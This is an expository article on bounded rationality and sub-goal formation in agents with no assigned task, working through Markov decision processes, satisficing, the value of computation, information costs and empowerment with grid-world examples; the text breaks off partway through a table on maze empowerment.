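# Bounded rationality and sub-goal formation in agents without an assigned task

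## What it means to act without an assigned task

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in observations and chooses actions in response. Designers usually build one for a purpose, such as winning at chess or washing dishes. In *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, Anthony (2017) instead asked how an agent might settle on a sensible course of action "without being told what to do".

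Deciding what to do without an assigned task would be hard even for an agent with unlimited computing power, though it could at least inspect every possible future before acting. Real agents have limited information, time and memory. Economists and psychologists call choosing well under such limits bounded rationality. These limits also raise the question of where sub-goals, the intermediate steps toward a larger goal, come from when nobody has set the larger goal.

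### The loop, and what goes missing without reward

Anthony describes an agent and its surroundings as a loop. At each time step the world is in some state, the agent's sensors register part of it, and the agent acts. The next state depends on the present state and the action. Sensors can miss part of an action's effect. For example, someone who flips the switch for a light in another room can see the switch move but not the light.

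The standard model of this loop in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, is the Markov decision process. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function p(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy assigns a probability to every action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t.

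For example, suppose an agent is in a world of two 3-by-3 rooms connected by one door cell, for a total of 19 cells. The agent occupies one cell at a time and senses which one it is in. It can move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was.

```
# # # # # # # # #
# . . . # . . G #
# . S . D . . . #
# . . . # . . . #
# # # # # # # # #
```

D is the door. Suppose the agent starts at S and receives a reward of 1 the first time it enters G, with γ = 0.9. G is six moves away, so S has a value of 0.9^6, or about 0.53. If the agent moves east, it will be five moves from G, where the value is 0.59. Any of the other three moves would leave it seven moves away, where the value is 0.48, so it should go east.

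If every reward is zero, all 4^19 (about 275 billion) policies that fix one move for each cell of the world tie. One of them shuttles between two neighbouring cells, and another pushes against the west wall for ever. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that optimising a reward amounts to picking out a non-empty set of best actions in each state, and any policy that keeps to those sets is optimal. With no reward, the set in every cell contains all four moves, so nothing can break the tie.

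Deleting the rewards leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. *CrossBFM* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, observes that an agent without reward can still learn the dynamics of its own policies. The successor representation is one form of this knowledge. It gives how often a policy will visit each cell, with later visits discounted. Every policy's discounted visits total 10 across the 19 cells. An agent that pushes against the west wall forever accumulates all 10 in a single cell, while one that shuttles between two neighbouring cells splits them into about 5.26 and 4.74. Multiplying the visits to each cell by its reward and adding up the results would give the policy's value, but without rewards the agent has no basis for preferring one distribution of visits to another.

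An agent without a reward function can still have a task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three other ways to specify one: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ordering of behaviours, and a partial ordering of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. One example is "always go in the same direction" on a grid. A reward that made always going east and always going north both optimal would also make it optimal to go east in some cells and north in others, which breaks the rule. A designer could impose this rule on an agent without writing a reward, and the agent would plainly have a task.

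An agent has no assigned task if its designer gives it no reward function, goal state or equivalent instruction. The designer still chooses the agent's sensors, the actions available to it and any intrinsic measure. An intrinsic measure is a quantity that the agent computes from its own actions, observations and model, and uses to rank states or actions.

### Objectives, goals and sub-goals

The word "goal" is too broad in ordinary use. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review that draws on neuroscience and machine learning, sorts its meanings into a hierarchy. The top level is a single unchanging objective, such as survival or exploration. Below it are temporary drives, such as thirst, and then goals, which are plans with an end state, such as walking to one of two nearby wells. An agent that drinks from the well has completed its goal but still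 has the objective of survival.

An objective is the lasting quantity that an agent maximises. A goal is an outcome it pursues for a time, and a sub-goal is an intermediate outcome that organises a longer course of action. An agent in the two rooms might have the objective of visiting as wide a variety of cells as possible. After a while in the left room, it adopts the goal of reaching G, and reaching the door becomes a sub-goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses "goal" more broadly, counting "never collide with anything" as an invariant goal of a self-driving car, alongside the transient goal of reaching a destination. Such a condition is never completed, so it works as a standing constraint on the pursuit of goals.

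The hierarchy is meant to prevent an infinite regress in which each goal needs a higher goal to explain it. The review ends the regress with one permanent objective that all the temporary goals serve. This is reasonable, though it leaves the choice of objective unexplained. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) traces intrinsically motivated behaviour to the fit between agent and environment rather than to a designer's choice of task. However, whether an agent lacks a task when a designer chose its objective remains in dispute.

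An observer can also see sub-goals where there are none. In one of Anthony's preliminary experiments, an agent on an open grid sensed only the direction back to the centre, and a fixed table turned each of the four possible readings into one of four moves. He ran all 256 such tables from 121 starting cells. One table sent every agent south-west, and agents that began north-east of the centre always passed through the centre cell. Anthony remarked that the centre "could be thought of as a subgoal", and it looks like one on a map of the routes, but a four-entry table does no planning and the centre does not organise the agent's behaviour. Regular passage through a place is therefore weak evidence of a sub-goal. A better test is whether the agent's method of choosing gives that place a role.

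### No task, a later task, and a task from a known set

Three situations go by similar names in the literature, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

In the purest case, the agent has no task and will not be given one. Anthony studies this case because explicit goals tend to hide an agent's default behaviour. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the everyday example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They can rank the two states without a current task.

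Language models are a more recent example. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six commercial models three times each, for ten cycles a run, with a prompt stating that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, including all six runs of the two OpenAI models, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In four it experimented on its own behaviour, and in seven it wrote philosophically about its own nature. The experiment shows that a system can produce organised activity without a task, but it is not a clean instance of the formal problem. The prompt hinted fairly strongly at what to do by describing the agent as designed for continuous exploration. The models also had habits from training, which Szeider considers the likely source of the patterns, and nobody can specify the quantity, if any, by which they ranked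 their options.

Much of the technical work studies agents that will receive a task later. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent first explores for a fixed number of episodes and records what happens. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function that an adversary may have designed, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records. In the two rooms, such an agent should try all 76 combinations of cell and move, even moves into walls, which look pointless, because the reward might depend on any of them. An agent that will never receive a task does not have this reason to try every combination.

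The two settings are easy to confuse because the same internal quantities appear in both. *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses intrinsic rewards to make an agent visit diverse states, then adapts the agent to a real task in perhaps a tenth as many steps. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, likewise present self-driven learning as a way to make new tasks easier to learn. Even Anthony describes his focus as the phase when the environment is new and there is no clear goal yet. The word "yet" introduces a future task as a possible standard of success.

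Finally, the designer may know the set from which the task will come. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) treats every state as a possible goal and rewards the agent for coming within a fixed distance of the chosen one. In the two rooms that makes 19 tasks, and a natural score is the share of the 19 cells that the agent can reach on demand. Di Ventura and colleagues consider a broader version, in which the designer specifies a set of reward functions but the agent does not know during training how often each will come up. The task also arrives later in this version, so the categories can overlap. In both versions the task eventually supplies a score, but if no task ever arrives, somebody has to justify the score separately.

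### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Most candidate measures come from information theory, which treats uncertainty as a quantity in bits. Three definitions are enough to follow them.

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures how uncertain it is. An agent that picks among four moves with equal probability has an action entropy of 2 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits: I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A), where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about S left once A is known. At the centre of a room, four equally likely moves lead to four different cells, so action and outcome share 2 bits. At the door, moving north or south runs into a wall and leaves the agent in place, so action and outcome share only 1.5 bits. Empowerment, the measure Anthony builds on, is the largest possible mutual information between an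 agent's next few actions and the state it then observes.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. Against a default of four equally likely moves, a policy of always going east has a divergence of 2 bits, while a policy of going east half the time and splitting the rest evenly among the other three moves has a divergence of about 0.21 bits. The order of the distributions matters because if the default is always going east, a policy of choosing all four moves equally often has infinite divergence, since it includes moves that have zero probability under the default.

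### What a formal account must supply

A theory of how an agent without an assigned task chooses needs a ranking of states or actions, a penalty or limit on computation, a rule for forming sub-goals, and a model of the environment.

The ranking replaces the missing reward. Anthony and his co-authors point out that an agent with no task still needs some way to tell its available actions and states apart. But the ranking depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The door ties with the room corners for last place under the one-step mutual information above. If the measure is instead the number of cells within three moves, the door comes first with 15 of the 19, while the north-west corner of the left room has 8.

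Looking further ahead takes more computation. There are 4,096 sequences of six moves and more than a billion of fifteen, although they all end in one of the same 19 cells. The agent also has to decide how much effort the decision deserves. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality to this choice and counts money, risk and human attention among the resources involved.

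Researchers disagree about what such limits do. The 2026 review of intrinsic motivation treats them as constraints on behaviour that something else drives. Anthony argues that the need to economise on information processing can itself push an agent towards structured behaviour. If he is right, an agent with the same ranking but no such limits would lack some of that structure.

A ranking alone does not produce sub-goals. An agent that follows the one-step ranking has no reason to seek out the door, and one that follows the three-move count walks to the door and stays there, so the door is its destination rather than a sub-goal. The door is still the obvious intermediate stop, because 81 of the 171 pairs of distinct cells lie in different rooms and every route between them goes through it. A theory needs a further rule, whether about memory, planning or the layout of the environment, that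 makes the door useful on the way to somewhere else.

All of this requires a model, and Anthony assumes that the agent already knows how its world works. He concedes that calculating empowerment takes a "God view", meaning the distribution of outcomes for every possible sequence of moves from a state. An imperfect model also works, but at some loss, which can be large. For example, an agent in the left room whose model shows a wall where the door is would plan as if its world had only nine cells, and no ranking would send it through the door. Testing an option the agent has never encountered may also do irreversible harm.

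## How limits on computation enter a theory of choice

In classical decision theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The theory leaves out the time and computation needed to find the best action, which in practice can outweigh the benefit of finding it.

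Researchers have brought limits on computation into theories of choice in several ways. An agent might settle for an outcome that is good enough, or weigh the benefit of each further calculation against the time and computing power it would use. It might also run a program that its designer chose with the machine's limits in mind, or score its options with a penalty for each bit by which its behavior departs from its default.

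### Settling for good enough

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) replaced the search for the best outcome with a search for an acceptable one, a procedure now called satisficing. Someone selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and any lower price as unsatisfactory. Simon called this boundary the "aspiration level", a term from psychology. Pay-offs then have only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The agent looks for a set of outcomes worth 1 and then for an action that can lead only to outcomes in that set.

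Simon defended giving offers only two values, acceptable or unacceptable, even though a seller who would accept $16,000 would still rather have $25,000. He argued that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. He added that two values can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

This can greatly reduce the computation needed. Simon estimated that sixteen moves of chess, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 lines of play. In two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for clearly won positions and then checked the opponent's replies. Two positions are not much evidence, but the reduction was about 22 orders of magnitude, so it would still be large even if his estimate were far off.

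The level is hard to set. Suppose an agent in the two rooms scores each cell by the number of cells within three moves, and accepts any cell that scores at least 11. It starts in the north-west corner of the left room, which scores 8, moves east to a cell that scores 10, then south to the centre of the room, which scores 11, and stops. The door, which scores 15, was two moves further on. If the level were 16, the agent would never stop looking, because no cell scores that much. Simon acknowledged that his procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory action exists or is unique.

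### The value of a further computation

An agent could instead decide case by case whether more thought is worthwhile. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this idea its standard form in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops computing and takes the action that looks best.

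Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, analysed a simple case in which an agent must choose between two options. The agent knows how often the first succeeds. It knows nothing about the second, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, but it can run simulations of that option, each of which comes out as a success or a failure.

Suppose that the known option succeeds half the time, that success has a utility of 1, and that each simulation reduces utility by 0.01. At the start, both options have an expected utility of 0.5. If the agent runs one simulation and it succeeds, the estimate for the unknown option rises to 2/3. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent takes the known option. These results are equally likely, so the simulation raises expected utility to about 0.583, a gain of 0.083, which is much more than the 0.01 it subtracts.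 Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy in this problem never runs more than λ(1−λ)/c − 3 simulations, where λ is the known option's success rate and c is the reduction in utility per simulation. Here the limit is 22.

One shortcut is to look only one computation ahead and stop when the next one would not be worthwhile by itself. Hay and colleagues point out that this myopic rule tends to stop too early, because changing a choice often takes more than one computation. Suppose the known option succeeds 70% of the time. A single simulated success would raise the estimate for the other option to only 2/3, which would not change the choice, so a myopic agent runs no simulations. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise it to 3/4. Simulating once, and again only after a success, gains about 0.017 on average, slightly more than the average computation penalty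 of 0.015, so the agent should start simulating.

The best policy can also deliberate for a long time. Suppose the unknown option succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability, and the known option succeeds half the time. A success followed by a failure returns the agent to its original beliefs, so if it was right to start simulating, it is right to continue. The expected number of simulations is finite, but there is no fixed maximum. An agent that deliberates optimally can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth.

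Hay and colleagues turned these ideas into approximate rules for choosing which lines of play to simulate in Go, and their rules beat the standard ones. More recently, *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) used the value of computation in a reward for training language models. The reward balances performance on a task against the computation used to produce the answer.

### Deciding how long to deliberate

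Working out the value of a simulation is also a computation, but these examples do not count it against the agent. Hay and colleagues show that the work needed to find the best policy in their simple problem grows with 1/c², where c is the penalty for each simulation. If that penalty falls to a tenth, deciding how many simulations to run can take about a hundred times as much work. The agent could first deliberate about whether that work is worthwhile, but this would take time too, as would deciding whether to do it, and so on with no natural end.

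The statistician I. J. Good defined "type II rationality" as maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), object that this standard is hard to meet even for a single decision, because choosing the best course of deliberation is often harder than the original problem. In practice, programmers replace that choice with a simple rule, such as a limit on how many moves ahead a chess program looks. These rules often work well, but type II rationality does not explain why an agent should follow a rule that is less than optimal.

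### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to optimise the program instead of the action or the deliberation. They start with a machine M, the set of programs it can run, a set of environments E with a probability for each, and a utility function over everything that happens in an environment. The value V(l, M, E) of a program l is the average utility that results when M runs l in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for M has a higher value:

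l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

Computation needs no separate penalty, because thinking time already affects the result. For example, a chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out loses the game. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so the number of different programs it can hold is 2 to the power of about 67 million. At least one of them has the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one it is, but it exists, unlike a program that plays perfectly and instantly.

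Russell and Subramanian also built provably optimal programs for a much easier problem, in which a mail-sorting machine has to read the address on a letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. In one of their examples, the program can use three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and when it arrives, the program uses the answer from the best rule it has finished.

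Running the rules in order from fastest to slowest has a value of 0.25. With probability 0.5 the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, when only the 2-second rule has finished, and with probability 0.3 it falls later, when the 5-second rule has also finished. The 7-second rule never finishes, because it would need until second 14. Running the 7-second rule alone has a value of 0.21, because it gives the best answers but beats the deadline only 30% of the time. Running the 5-second rule alone has a value of 0.25. A designer can do this arithmetic once, and the machine can then sort letters without calculating how long to deliberate.

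This ends the regress for the agent. Its program may reason about its own reasoning or follow a fixed rule, whichever scores better, and it does not have to justify the choice while it runs. But the designer still has to search through the programs in limited time, so the problem of how long to deliberate has moved to the designer. This is usually worthwhile, since a month of design work may produce a program that sorts millions of letters. The answer is less satisfying for an agent that is supposed to work out its own behaviour, because somebody else has already done the optimising. The result also holds only for the chosen environments, so a program that is optimal for ordinary mail may do badly in the Christmas rush.

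### Putting a price on information

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) measure how much information processing a choice requires by how far deliberation moves the agent from its default behaviour. Before deliberating, the agent has a prior probability p₀(x) of taking each action x. Deliberation changes this distribution to p(x).

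Ortega and Braun derive the cost from three requirements. It must depend only on the probabilities, be higher for less probable outcomes, and add up across steps, so that the cost of a change made in two steps equals the sum of the costs of the steps. Only a logarithm meets all three. Narrowing eight equally likely actions to four, then two, then one has a cost of one bit per step, and going straight from eight to one has the same total cost of three bits. They compare this to pushing a gas molecule into half of its box at a constant temperature, since each halving of the space takes the same amount of work.

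The average information cost of moving from p₀ to p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖p₀). Writing 1/β for the price of information, the agent maximises

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The solution is

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)).

An action's probability is therefore its prior probability multiplied by the exponential of β times its utility, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is optimal, take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it to get U(x) = (1/β){ln[p*(x)/p₀(x)] + ln Z}. Putting this in place of U(x) in the quantity to be maximised makes the p₀ terms cancel, which leaves

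(1/β)[ln Z − D(p‖p*)].

Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the unique best distribution.

Suppose three actions have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the prior is uniform, and β is 2:

| Utility | Prior probability | exp(2 × utility) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

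Expected utility rises from 0.5 under the prior to about 0.79, and the agent uses about 0.38 bits of information. At this β, each bit subtracts roughly 0.35 units of utility, so the total deduction is 0.13 and the net utility is 0.65. The agent does better by sometimes making mistakes than by always taking the best action, which would give a utility of 1 but require 1.58 bits. The deduction would then be 0.55, leaving 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 it would get without deliberating.

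As β approaches zero, the penalty on information becomes so large that the agent keeps its prior. As β grows, the agent approaches the perfect maximiser of classical theory, and at β = 10 it takes the best action 99.3% of the time. A good habit, meaning a prior that favours the best action, also reduces the information the agent needs. With β back at 2 and a prior of 0.8 for the best action and 0.1 for each of the others, expected utility is 0.96 and the agent needs only about 0.13 bits.

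The formula makes more sense as a description of what a limited agent does than as a recipe for choosing, because an agent that has looked up all three utilities to calculate the probabilities could just pick the highest. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that produces the same probabilities without comparing all the options. The agent draws an action at random from its prior and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − T)), where T is a target at least as high as the best utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again.

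With T = 1, the agent in the example accepts the three actions with probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and needs two draws on average. Raising T to 1.5 does not change how often it chooses each action but increases the average to 5.4 draws, so an unrealistic target wastes effort. Genewein and colleagues call T an aspiration level, a term Simon might also have used for it. Unlike Simon's house seller, who never accepts an unsatisfactory price, this agent sometimes accepts the worst action.

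### Paying for information over a whole course of action

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* (2011), applied an information cost to sequences of actions in a Markov decision process. Alongside expected future reward, they defined the "information-to-go", the divergence between the distribution over future states and actions and a prior in which each step is independent of the one before. They showed that the information-to-go from any point is the expected information cost of the next step plus the information-to-go from there. An agent can therefore calculate it recursively, as reinforcement learning does with expected reward, instead of summing over every possible future.

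The penalty for a step has two parts: how much the agent's action shifts the probabilities of the next state from the prior, and how much its choice of action depends on the current state.

The two rooms illustrate how actions depend on states. An agent that wants to reach G in as few moves as possible could go east whenever a shortest route allows it. It would then go east in 14 of the 18 cells other than G, north in three and south in one, so knowing the cell would remove an average of 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the action. The agent could instead go north or south whenever a shortest route allows it. It would then go north in nine cells, east in six and south in three, and the average would be 1.46 bits. Both policies reach G in the fewest possible moves from every cell, so a standard reward-maximising agent has no reason to prefer either. An agent penalised for using information about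 its position should prefer the first. If the penalty were large enough, it might go east everywhere, which requires no information about its position but reaches G from only two cells.

Tishby and Polani acknowledge that their calculation uses a view of the whole system that the agent may not have. Finding a policy that needs little information can take far more computation than following it. Their measure includes the information a policy uses but not the computation needed to find it, so it does not avoid the regress. A designer could do that computation in advance, as in Russell and Subramanian's account.

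### How an information cost groups situations together

Limited computation can make agents accept less than the best option, stop early or make mistakes. Genewein and colleagues argue that it can also give their behaviour a structure that an unlimited agent would not need.

In their version, the agent observes a situation before acting. They show that the best prior is the agent's average behaviour across all situations, which makes the average information cost equal to the mutual information between situation and action. This cost is zero when the agent responds to every situation in the same way, and it rises as the agent tailors its actions to the situation.

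Their example is a shop's recommendation system. A customer buys one of 13 items, such as a laptop, a coffee machine or grapes. The system can recommend the one product that goes best with it, such as a laptop sleeve, which is worth 3 units of utility. It can also recommend the best-selling item in the same category, such as computers or fruit, for 2.2 units, or the best-seller in a broader group, either electronics or food, for 1.6. If customers buy all 13 items equally often, the utility left after paying for information is:

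| Recommendation | Utility | Bits needed | Net at β = 1 | Net at β = 1.3 | Net at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for each item | 3.0 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 1.03 | 1.72 |
| Best-seller in the category | 2.2 | 1.99 | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| Best-seller in the broad group | 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.25 |

Of these three policies, the broad-group policy is best at β = 1, the category policy at β = 1.3, and the individual-item policy at β = 2. Genewein and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed the full solution, which can mix recommendations. At β = 1.3, the system recommended category best-sellers for most purchases and made specific recommendations for only three items. As they increased β, the set of recommendations stayed the same for a while and then changed abruptly, usually to a finer level of detail.

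They also applied a penalty for using information to perception. In a simulation, an animal met insects, rodents and big cats, with three possible sizes in each group. It could ambush the other animal, sneak up on it, flee, or use hunting methods suited to particular prey. When the penalty was low, the animal's best percepts distinguished the sizes of insect but treated all rodents alike and all big cats alike, because more detail would not have improved its response. When the researchers made the penalty ten times larger for information used in choosing an action, it outweighed the benefit of hunting insects and rodents differently. The best percepts then distinguished only predators from prey.

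For comparison, Genewein and colleagues designed a sensor by hand that reported the other animal's size with some noise. When the capacity for choosing an action was tightly limited, this sensor led to about the same utility as the optimised one but processed more information. When perception was tightly limited and both sensors carried the same amount of information, the hand-designed one did worse. The optimised sensor used its limited capacity to recognise big cats reliably. The researchers have no proof that their algorithm finds the best solution when perception and action are both limited, so better percepts may exist.

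These examples partly support Anthony's view that the need to economise on information can push an agent towards structured behaviour. With no penalty for using information, the same shop system would treat all 13 purchases separately, so the penalty does affect its behaviour. But the designers had already included category best-sellers among the available recommendations and given them good scores, so the groupings came from the utility function and the penalty only determined which ones the system used.

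*The Value of Abstraction*, a review of research on reinforcement learning, identifies further benefits of treating similar things alike, including better exploration and generalisation. But treating similar things alike is not the same as forming a sub-goal, because a category of purchases is not an intermediate step toward a goal. Forming a sub-goal might require a different limit. For example, the agent might be able to store only a certain number of action sequences, or planning might take enough computation to make breaking a route into parts worthwhile.

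### The utility function comes from outside

All of these accounts start with a utility function. Simon assumes that each outcome has a pay-off, and Hay and colleagues assume that each option has a utility for the simulations to estimate. Tishby and Polani take rewards as part of the problem. Russell and Subramanian are the most explicit, writing that the utility function "should be seen as external to the agent" and that it defines the designer's problem.

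If every outcome has a utility of zero, these accounts give an agent almost no guidance. A satisficing agent accepts the first outcome it finds, or rejects every outcome if its aspiration level is above zero. No computation can improve the decision, so the agent stops thinking immediately. Every program is bounded-optimal, including one that does nothing. In Ortega and Braun's rule, exp(β × 0) is 1 for every action, so the agent keeps its prior and continues its existing habits.

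A penalty on the information a policy uses can break some of the ties between policies in the two rooms, but not in a useful way. When the prior is the agent's own average behaviour, the policies with the lowest penalty are those that ignore which cell the agent is in, such as pushing against the west wall for ever. Limits on computation therefore cannot replace a preference, and an agent without an assigned task needs some other quantity to maximise. Tishby and Polani mention a few candidates, including empowerment, that need no external reward and are based on the flow of information between an agent and its environment.

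## Empowerment as a measure of control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a utility function that a designer would not have to rewrite for each new problem. They compared it to mobility in Othello, the number of moves open to a player, which is worth having even before the player knows which move to make. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same sensor reading has no empowerment. An agent that can reliably produce either of two readings has one bit.

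### Actions as messages

Information theory describes communication as a channel. A sender chooses an input x, and a receiver gets an output y with probability p(y|x). The amount of information that gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x).

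Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as both sender and receiver. It sends a message by acting, the environment carries the message, and the agent receives it through its sensors. If the agent is in state s and takes n actions before it looks at the result, its n-step empowerment is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s), over all distributions p(a₁…aₙ).

Each input is a whole sequence of actions, which the agent fixes in advance. In a closed-loop version, the agent could adjust later actions to what it senses.

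The probabilities that achieve this maximum do not describe what the agent will do. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures potential influence, so an agent can have high empowerment without ever moving. An agent that acts on the measure usually follows a greedy rule, in which it calculates the empowerment of the states it could reach next and moves towards the one with the highest value.

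### Counting outcomes on a grid

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move north, south, east or west, and looks two steps ahead. It has 16 possible sequences of moves, but they lead to only nine different cells. North then east ends in the same cell as east then north, and four sequences return the agent to its starting cell.

When each sequence has one certain outcome, knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the end cell. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the end cell, which is highest when all the end cells are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinct end cells. Here the 16 sequences lead to nine cells, so empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. It would be 4 bits if they led to 16 different cells. In a corner, where two of the four moves run into walls, the agent can reach only six cells in two steps, so its empowerment is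 2.58 bits.

Counting does not work when outcomes are uncertain. The standard method for the general case is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a guess at the best probabilities and improves it in rounds. In each round, it first calculates how far the outcomes of each sequence a differ from the agent's average outcomes:

d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)], summed over all end states s.

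Here p(s) is the overall probability of ending in s under the current guess. The algorithm then multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power of d(a) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Sequences with distinctive outcomes become more likely, and redundant ones become less likely.

On the open grid, a natural first guess gives each of the 16 sequences a probability of 1/16. One round then goes as follows:

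| End cell | Sequences that reach it | p(s) at first | d(a) | New probability of each sequence | New p(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cell | 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/36 | 1/9 |
| Each of 4 diagonal neighbours | 2 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/18 | 1/9 |
| Each of 4 cells two steps away in a straight line | 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The average of d(a) is the current estimate of empowerment. It is 3 bits under the first guess, because the agent returns to its starting cell a quarter of the time, and rises to 3.17 bits after one round. One round gives the exact answer whenever each sequence has only one possible outcome.

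The algorithm can need more rounds when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose an agent can stay where it is, which always works, or push at a stiff door, which lets it through half the time. With a reliable door it would have 1 bit of empowerment. Starting from equal probabilities, d is 0.415 for staying and 0.208 for pushing, so the first estimate is 0.311 bits. One round changes the probabilities to 0.536 for staying and 0.464 for pushing, and the estimate rises to 0.317 bits. With further rounds, the estimate approaches 0.322 bits and the probability of pushing approaches 40%. The agent still has two actions and two possible outcomes, but its empowerment is below 1 bit because ending up on the near side of the door doesn't show which action it took.

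The kind of noise also affects empowerment. At the centre of a room, four reliable moves give an agent 2 bits. If each move fails 20% of the time and leaves the agent in place, empowerment falls to 1.6 bits. If each failed move instead takes the agent in one of the other three directions at random, it falls to 0.96 bits, because a failed move then looks like a successful move in a different direction. If the direction is completely random, the agent can still end up in any of four cells, but its empowerment is zero because its choice of move doesn't affect which one.

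### What the agent can sense

Klyubin and colleagues used an agent on an infinite grid to show how much empowerment depends on the agent's sensors. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, so in n steps it could reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. In two steps it could reach 13 cells, rather than the nine possible if it had to move every step, and in five steps it could reach 61. Its five-step empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere on the grid.

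They then added a box. When the box was fixed in place, empowerment fell slightly near it, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some routes. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment rose near it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because two routes to the same cell counted as different outcomes if they left the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not sense its position, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere, because the agent could not tell where the box had moved.

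This gives a designer a way to steer the agent without writing a reward. Salge and colleagues suggest computing empowerment from a location sensor alone if the agent should concentrate on changing its location. In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi define "object empowerment", which counts only the positions that an agent can give to one chosen object. In their grid worlds, the agent can push the object, a can, or equip a tool to move it. They call a tool useful if the agent has more object empowerment with the tool's actions than with its own. They combine the measure with an ordinary reward for getting the can to a waste bin. Even without that reward, a designer who restricts the sensor to the can has largely decided what the agent will try to control, but not where the can should go.

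An agent's control also depends on what it knows about its present situation. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, but the wiring is reversed in half of all rooms. An agent that knows how its room is wired has 1 bit of control over the lamp, while one that doesn't know has none, because each button is as likely to turn the lamp on as off. Salge and colleagues report more generally that, on average, knowing more about the state of the world can raise an agent's calculated empowerment but never lower it.

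### Does a local measure find central places?

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead might do badly in a large world. Klyubin and colleagues tested this in a 10-by-10 maze by calculating the empowerment of every cell over several horizons:

| Horizon | Lowest empowerment | Highest empowerment | Cells in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 |
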